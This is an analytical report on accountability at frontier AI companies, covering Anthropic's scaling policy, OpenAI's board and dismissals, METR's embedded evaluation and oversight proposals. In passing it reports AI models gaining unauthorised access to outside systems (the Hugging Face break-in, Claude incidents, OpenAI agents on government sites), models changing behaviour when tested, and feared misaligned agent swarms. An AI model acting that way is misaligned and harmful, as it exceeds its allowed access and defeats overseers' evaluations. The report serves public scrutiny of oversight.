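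In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such promises from AI companies. Anthropic can answer that it had also committed to updating the policy regularly, but that would mean the promise to pause lasted only as long as Anthropic wanted it to, and that the employees who described it as binding were wrong. Anthropic calls its approach "iterative" on its policy page (2026) and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, so anyone who accuses it of breaking the policy has to check which version was in force at the time.

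### A call to slow down, then a six-week delay

Seven months after dropping the pause, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's test models had behaved as what he called a "fanatically devoted collective" during their July break-in. The following Monday, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

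Amodei promised much less than he called for. His plan had three steps: admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's; agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries; and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". So Anthropic could keep its September promise by admitting the evaluators while training models as fast as before.

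The S-1 followed six weeks later. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would have evaluators but would not otherwise pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too. This matches what Amodei had written in his essay, though the title may have led some readers to expect more.

Another part of the filing is harder to reconcile with the essay. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan Anthropic presented to investors as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. In September, Amodei, the chief executive, had written that this process could outrun people's ability to control it and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

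Amodei (2026) offered a partial answer on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that self-improvement is a matter of degree. Anthropic has used AI for years to write code that filters training data, which he considers mundane. At the other extreme, models would build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. The two documents are therefore compatible, as long as Anthropic stops short of that extreme. He suggested that the law should set the limit by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

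In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it had at the time. He wrote that no incident, or suspected incident, had prompted the decision, although ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) might suggest to a reader that something had gone wrong.

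Here Anthropic did more than it had promised, but it also did alone, on a small scale, something close to what it had said in February could make the world less safe. An earlier Anthropic report, summarised by Fudan University, had concluded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presumably thinks that a company can lose six weeks and stay competitive, but that an open-ended pause would leave it unable to compete.

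The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts.

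Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering the delay's effect on Anthropic, which can lose customers when a product comes out six weeks late even if the research behind it hardly slows. Lifland was considering how much the delay helped everyone else. By Lifland's estimate, a smaller-sounding measure in the same essay could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

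Outsiders also can't yet confirm that the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that by faking a pause the company would lose a lot of trust for little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. It would be easy to test the commenter's suspicion against the company's original training schedule and records of computer use, which embedded evaluators might be able to see.

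Anthropic closed its share sale on 20 November, the same month the postponed run was due to start. Ten days later, Amodei announced the delay, saying only that the company had "recently decided" on it. If it decided before the sale closed, investors would probably have wanted to know, and the final prospectus is the place to check whether they were told.

### Was Altman candid with OpenAI's board?

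When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it accused him of not being "consistently candid". To meet that standard, a chief executive must give directors the accurate information they need to supervise him, in time for them to act on it. The board gave no examples at first, so nobody could check whether Altman had failed to do this.

In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) in *Musk v. Altman*. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, and that on its first page he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the matter disappear.

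Sutskever also testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. His deposition is good evidence that he believed what he said he did when he voted, and had reasons to, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as the memo described. Altman's defenders can fairly add that Sutskever changed sides within days, although he did so when the company seemed about to collapse.

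Helen Toner, another of the four, made more specific claims in a podcast interview in May 2024, where she was not under oath. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular, which makes Altman's failure to tell the board about the launch easier to understand. The company said that he had held the startup fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it, and he gave up control of it in 2024. Neither point explains why he didn't tell the board. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had treated a director who he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he should have shown "more grace and care", but he didn't concede that he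 had deceived anyone.

That month OpenAI also announced the result of the independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust. The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted the review, examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. That conclusion does not establish that he had been candid. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers assessed Toner's claims or Sutskever's memo.

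The May 2026 verdict that Musk had sued too late didn't settle whether Altman misled his directors in 2023. Even if Musk had sued in time, the main issue would have been whether OpenAI betrayed the purpose for which he had given it money. Altman could have kept every promise to Musk and still misled the directors, or the reverse. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Altman was honest with them, or show that the jury accepted the testimony his critics cite.

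Two of Toner's three examples are about things Altman did not say, and it is hard to prove that someone kept quiet on purpose. Her claim about safety processes should be easier to check, because if Altman told the directors that a safety review had taken place, there should be records of whether it had. Publishing the full WilmerHale report would probably do more to resolve this than another trial.

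### What Amodei has said about handing decisions to AI

The Axios story about Anthropic employees who would hand some decisions to superintelligent AI came out on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on anonymous sources for the employees' views and on Amodei's public remarks for his. Readers who confuse these two kinds of evidence will draw a stronger conclusion than either supports.

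The anonymous sources described a consensus "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This description leaves the number of employees unclear and combines a prediction with a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the view was very common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's good."

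Mills also mentioned a slide from several years ago that came to light in a lawsuit. It described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An old slide can't show what the company's leaders think now, and this one might have been a joke.

Amodei's own remarks are stronger evidence, because anyone can look them up:

- In a 2024 essay he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, perhaps on principles "derived from human values".
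- In November 2024 he said that AI systems might lead scientific research and give instructions to humans.
- In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to let AI take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases".
- The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

Elsewhere he has said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where AI would decide better.

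Amodei replied within hours in a post that *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes at length. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will", the more dramatic claim that the headline had also focused on. Mills had mostly reported a milder claim about giving up some decision-making power, and had attributed the worry about free will to critics.

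On the milder version, Anthropic's CEO distinguished between governing people, which AI should never do, and carrying out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more freedom for AI could save many lives (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). This is consistent with his earlier remarks only if they recommended handing over nothing more than tasks. His remarks on research and safety-critical work fit well enough. An economy in which AI decides who gets what looks much more like government, though he offered it as a possibility, not a plan. Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into either category. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and it would have helped if he had.

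Anthropic's conduct can also be compared with his distinction. A spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, and the company told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". Each piece of that work is a task, but together the pieces shape how the next model will behave, and it would be useful to know which choices about that behavior people still make.

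Much of the public criticism came from competitors. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Amodei said the things he is quoted as saying, whatever his rivals' motives for drawing attention to them. Motives matter more for the anonymous claims, because readers can't tell whether a source works at Anthropic or competes with it.

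Reporters can check leaders' slogans against how their companies' products behave. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people should keep control, OpenAI should be able to name decisions that its products leave to people but Anthropic's Claude makes itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his competitors do nothing different. A reporter could test his claim by giving both companies' agents the same work and recording when each one stops to ask permission.

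### Predictions, and promises nobody can break

Forecasts are easier to check than promises, at least when they include a number and a date. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped*. He found that the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much progress, while almost everyone else had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) were the furthest off. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had $100 billion by July.

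Todd's forecasts were also too cautious. He predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September.

This is evidence against the suspicion that AI leaders exaggerate progress to attract investors. But leaders have advantages over outsiders in forecasting, since they see models before release and can assign staff to make a forecast come true. Accurate forecasts about the technology also don't show whether a leader will keep promises about safety.

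Even forecasts with numbers can be ambiguous. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic has since passed that figure in its own codebase, but his prediction was about code in general, and an AI company is about the most favourable place to test it.

His September 2026 forecast will be harder to score. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, he could say that the capability existed but nobody misused it, or that companies heeded the warning, and both might be true. Testing in a sealed network whether models could do this would be more informative than waiting.

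Outsiders also cannot check some of the most important promises. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Only he and his colleagues know whether they still believe this. The 2023 policy at least tied a pause to capability levels and safeguards that someone might have examined, so critics could tell when Anthropic had abandoned it.

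Critics who punish only broken promises give companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Anthropic has taken more criticism for dropping its promise to pause than most of its competitors have for never making one. Graders can correct for this by giving credit for precise commitments and marking down empty ones. Amodei could help by saying what evidence would make him stop and naming someone outside the company who would get to see it.

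## Can employees and outside evaluators check a company's leaders?

Employees see decisions that never appear in a prospectus or a safety report. After OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic's staff searched about 141,000 records of the company's own tests. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), they found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. No outsider could have run that search without Anthropic's permission.

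Employees who might criticise a company's leaders depend on those leaders for their pay, shares and access to the evidence. Outside evaluators don't need a salary from the company, but they see only what it agrees to show them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

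OpenAI said the three fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't describe the violations. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

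The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other OpenAI bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. The letter and their posts on X give a different story for each of them:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
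- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the mailbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes keeping their written reasoning useful to the people checking it. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

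In the letter, the three also deny that any of them leaked information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Nobody disputes that Korbak talked to METR, but it is unclear whether he told it something he shouldn't have, and OpenAI hasn't said which rule he broke. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but that doesn't amount to denying his account. It may have good reasons to say little. An employer that publishes accusations against named people risks a lawsuit, and describing a leak can spread the leaked information further. The three naturally describe their own conduct in the best light.

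According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI punishes people for voicing concerns.

The dismissals could still make staff more cautious, whatever OpenAI's motive was. An engineer who can't tell what Korbak did wrong doesn't know how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The SSC could ask to see the rules in force over the summer and Korbak's messages to METR. One of its members, Paul Christiano, might have to recuse himself from that review, because METR began as a project of the research centre he founded.

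OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. By his account, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. He said the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive details. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If he and Balesni both describe their actions accurately, OpenAI had gone more than two years without making clear whether such precautions were enough.

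### One researcher left Anthropic and another stayed

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown. He said that the laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment stress-testing, which looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

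Anthropic deserves some credit for tolerating criticism from Hubinger, a senior safety researcher. His statement that it has no plan for the hardest part is awkward for a company that justifies its existence by its safety research. But Amodei regularly warns of catastrophe himself, so Hubinger's pessimism doesn't contradict the company's message much. A harder test would be whether an employee could publicly call a particular Anthropic safety report misleading and keep the job.

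Coxon can speak more freely now, but he no longer sees what happens inside the company. Both men's public warnings were also mainly judgements about where AI is heading. Such judgements are useful coming from people who build these systems, but outsiders can't check them the way they could check a claim that a company had skipped a test.

### The contracts that kept former staff quiet

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Vox reported that May that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

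Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with such clauses and his signature. He had the opportunity to read the documents, but may not have read them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the obligations were mutual.

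Anthropic had used milder non-disparagement agreements than OpenAI's. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of the seven founders who now hold the deciding votes, replied that the company had put such terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. He said Anthropic had come to see that the terms conflicted with its mission, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The removals began two weeks after the Vox report, so OpenAI's embarrassment probably influenced the decision.

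In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies asked for broader protection in a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after those channels had failed.

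Former OpenAI employees can now criticize the company, but they still have a duty to keep its secrets. They can say that OpenAI is reckless, but may still be unable to reveal the document that would prove it. OpenAI's case against Korbak, Wang and Balesni rests on this duty of confidentiality, which no company could do without entirely. For example, executives couldn't discuss a security flaw by email if every recipient were free to forward the message.

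### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report danger. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

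The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter.

The protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so Hubinger would very likely qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. It also covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which leaves out outside evaluators like METR. This part of SB 53 therefore doesn't protect an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company allows, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

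A federal bill would go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from using contracts to remove the protection. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It too protects reports to officials, to Congress or within the company, so it wouldn't clearly cover a conversation with METR.

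When Anthropic became a listed company, its staff also gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. If the prospectus had described Anthropic's safeguards falsely, an employee who reported this to a supervisor or a federal agency could rely on that law. OpenAI's employees generally can't rely on it until their company sells shares to the public.

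### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest study of a single company, METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

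METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included training compute figures, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

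That result depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but said this judgement is substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the speed of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2.

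### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a less careful company catch up, so someone who fears an AI race should want at least some of them to stay secret. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell from the safety reason alone whether the company cut more than it needed to. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

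The redactions matter most for judging whether progress will keep speeding up. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine part of the case that research has sped up, but have to trust METR on whether anything will slow it down. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not have settled the question, but ambiguous evidence benefits from more readers. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and wants Congress to see the full version.

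### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

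Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to work out a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets an early warning threshold at two. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

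Anthropic's public sentence was close to its best estimate, so it is hard to call it false. But it left out an uncertainty about a threshold the company had set for itself, which the company had recorded privately. A reader of the public report would have come away more confident than Anthropic was. Filings and journalists seldom expose this sort of gap, and METR found it because it had both the public and private versions.

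Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's report may have hastened that statement, but Anthropic was already moving towards making it.

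METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

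### How far the companies have carried out their September promises

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started doing so. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

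Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six people from METR have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

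Those terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the categories it announced in October allow. METR had begun that work in August, which may explain the difference. METR's next large report should show whether the narrower terms leave more evidence unredacted, or whether "model architectures" covers most of what Anthropic wants to hide.

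Accenture's position is weaker. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025, the two companies also announced a partnership to sell Claude-based services to businesses. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when more companies buy Claude.

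OpenAI's progress is harder to see. It had already let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident before Altman's promise, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced who will have lasting access or on what terms, and it dismissed METR's technical contact within three weeks of the promise. Korbak and colleagues said they feared OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work.

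### Who can look, publish and stop

| | Employees | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Daily, but often limited to their own area | Similar to that of internal risk staff, while Anthropic allows it |
| Independence | Rely on the company for pay and shares | Takes no payment, but needs the company's access and models |
| Freedom to publish | Can criticise, but can reveal secrets only to certain officials and in certain cases | Publishes its own conclusions, subject to redactions |
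| Stop authority | None alone, though a mass resignation can force a decision | None |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

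METR's published work partly answers the concern about social ties. METR wrote that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the company might have missed its own warning threshold, which evaluators who were only protecting their friends probably wouldn't have written. Social ties could still affect which questions METR asks, and readers can't see the ones it didn't think of. Access also isn't enough by itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

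Gyges is more convincing about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove those examiners, and they work for an agency that can punish it. The most METR could do is leave and explain why. That could embarrass Anthropic badly, but the model in question might already be in use by then.

Employees and evaluators also depend on each other. METR's staff need people at the company to tell them where to look, and they will learn much less if those people are afraid to talk, even when they work in its office. Employees who can't publish a document may be able to show it to METR if the company permits it.

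Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Employees acting together have had more power, though OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to make the board bring back the chief executive. Employees may lose this leverage if AI models come to do most of a company's research, because the company would then have less to fear from a walkout by its researchers.

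## What independent oversight has been adopted or proposed?

METR can look inside Anthropic and publish its opinion, but it can't make the company do anything. About a dozen other arrangements are in force, under negotiation or only proposed. Some would let an outsider block a model, while others would leave that decision with the company.

Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Who appoints the overseer?
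- What may the overseer see?
- Can the overseer stop a decision?
- What penalty follows if a company defies the overseer?
- Does the arrangement reach named leaders, or only the company?

Strength in one aspect of oversight doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over its 2025 agreement but has no right to advance notice of new models.

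### What six companies signed at the White House

The "morally binding" commitment of 29 September 2026 is officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

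1. Internal controls that track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

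The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to working together on safety, and Austin thinks the accord looks like a soft waiver of that law.

The White House announced no way to enforce the companies' safety commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days later he named a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage relations with the companies. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is unclear what would happen to a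 company that missed the accord's deadline.

Each company also chooses its own auditor and board committee. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg said the reports would go to each company's board. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, so the directors judging his safety decisions would depend on him for their seats. Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI have somewhat more independence because of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, respectively.

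Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the models because they are so complex. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes this problem seriously because overseers need to be able to evaluate what they oversee, and some models can now tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost contrasts these models with the more than 1,250 AI medical devices that the American regulator had authorised by early 2025. Most of those devices do one narrow job that the regulator's reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI.

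But complexity is a poor reason to leave the checking to companies. A model too complicated for an outside specialist is also too complicated for a board committee of executives from other industries. Outsiders have also caught things that a company missed. OpenAI's agents accessed websites belonging to the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Görgen reports that OpenAI didn't notice until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out.

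Rost compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments by frontier companies the weakest design. These are one person's ratings, made before the accord. Rost also can't tell whether such commitments are weak because the models are hard to judge or because the companies wrote the commitments themselves.

### What California and the European Union already require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company ensures that its own people carry it out. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty for as long as the promise stays in the framework. A company can change the framework, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. If Anthropic dropped another commitment as significant as its promise to pause, it would have to explain why, but it wouldn't need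 anyone's permission.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, and nobody can use the law to halt a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at its August revenue rate. Bad publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

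The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter asks companies to decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides independent assurance. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

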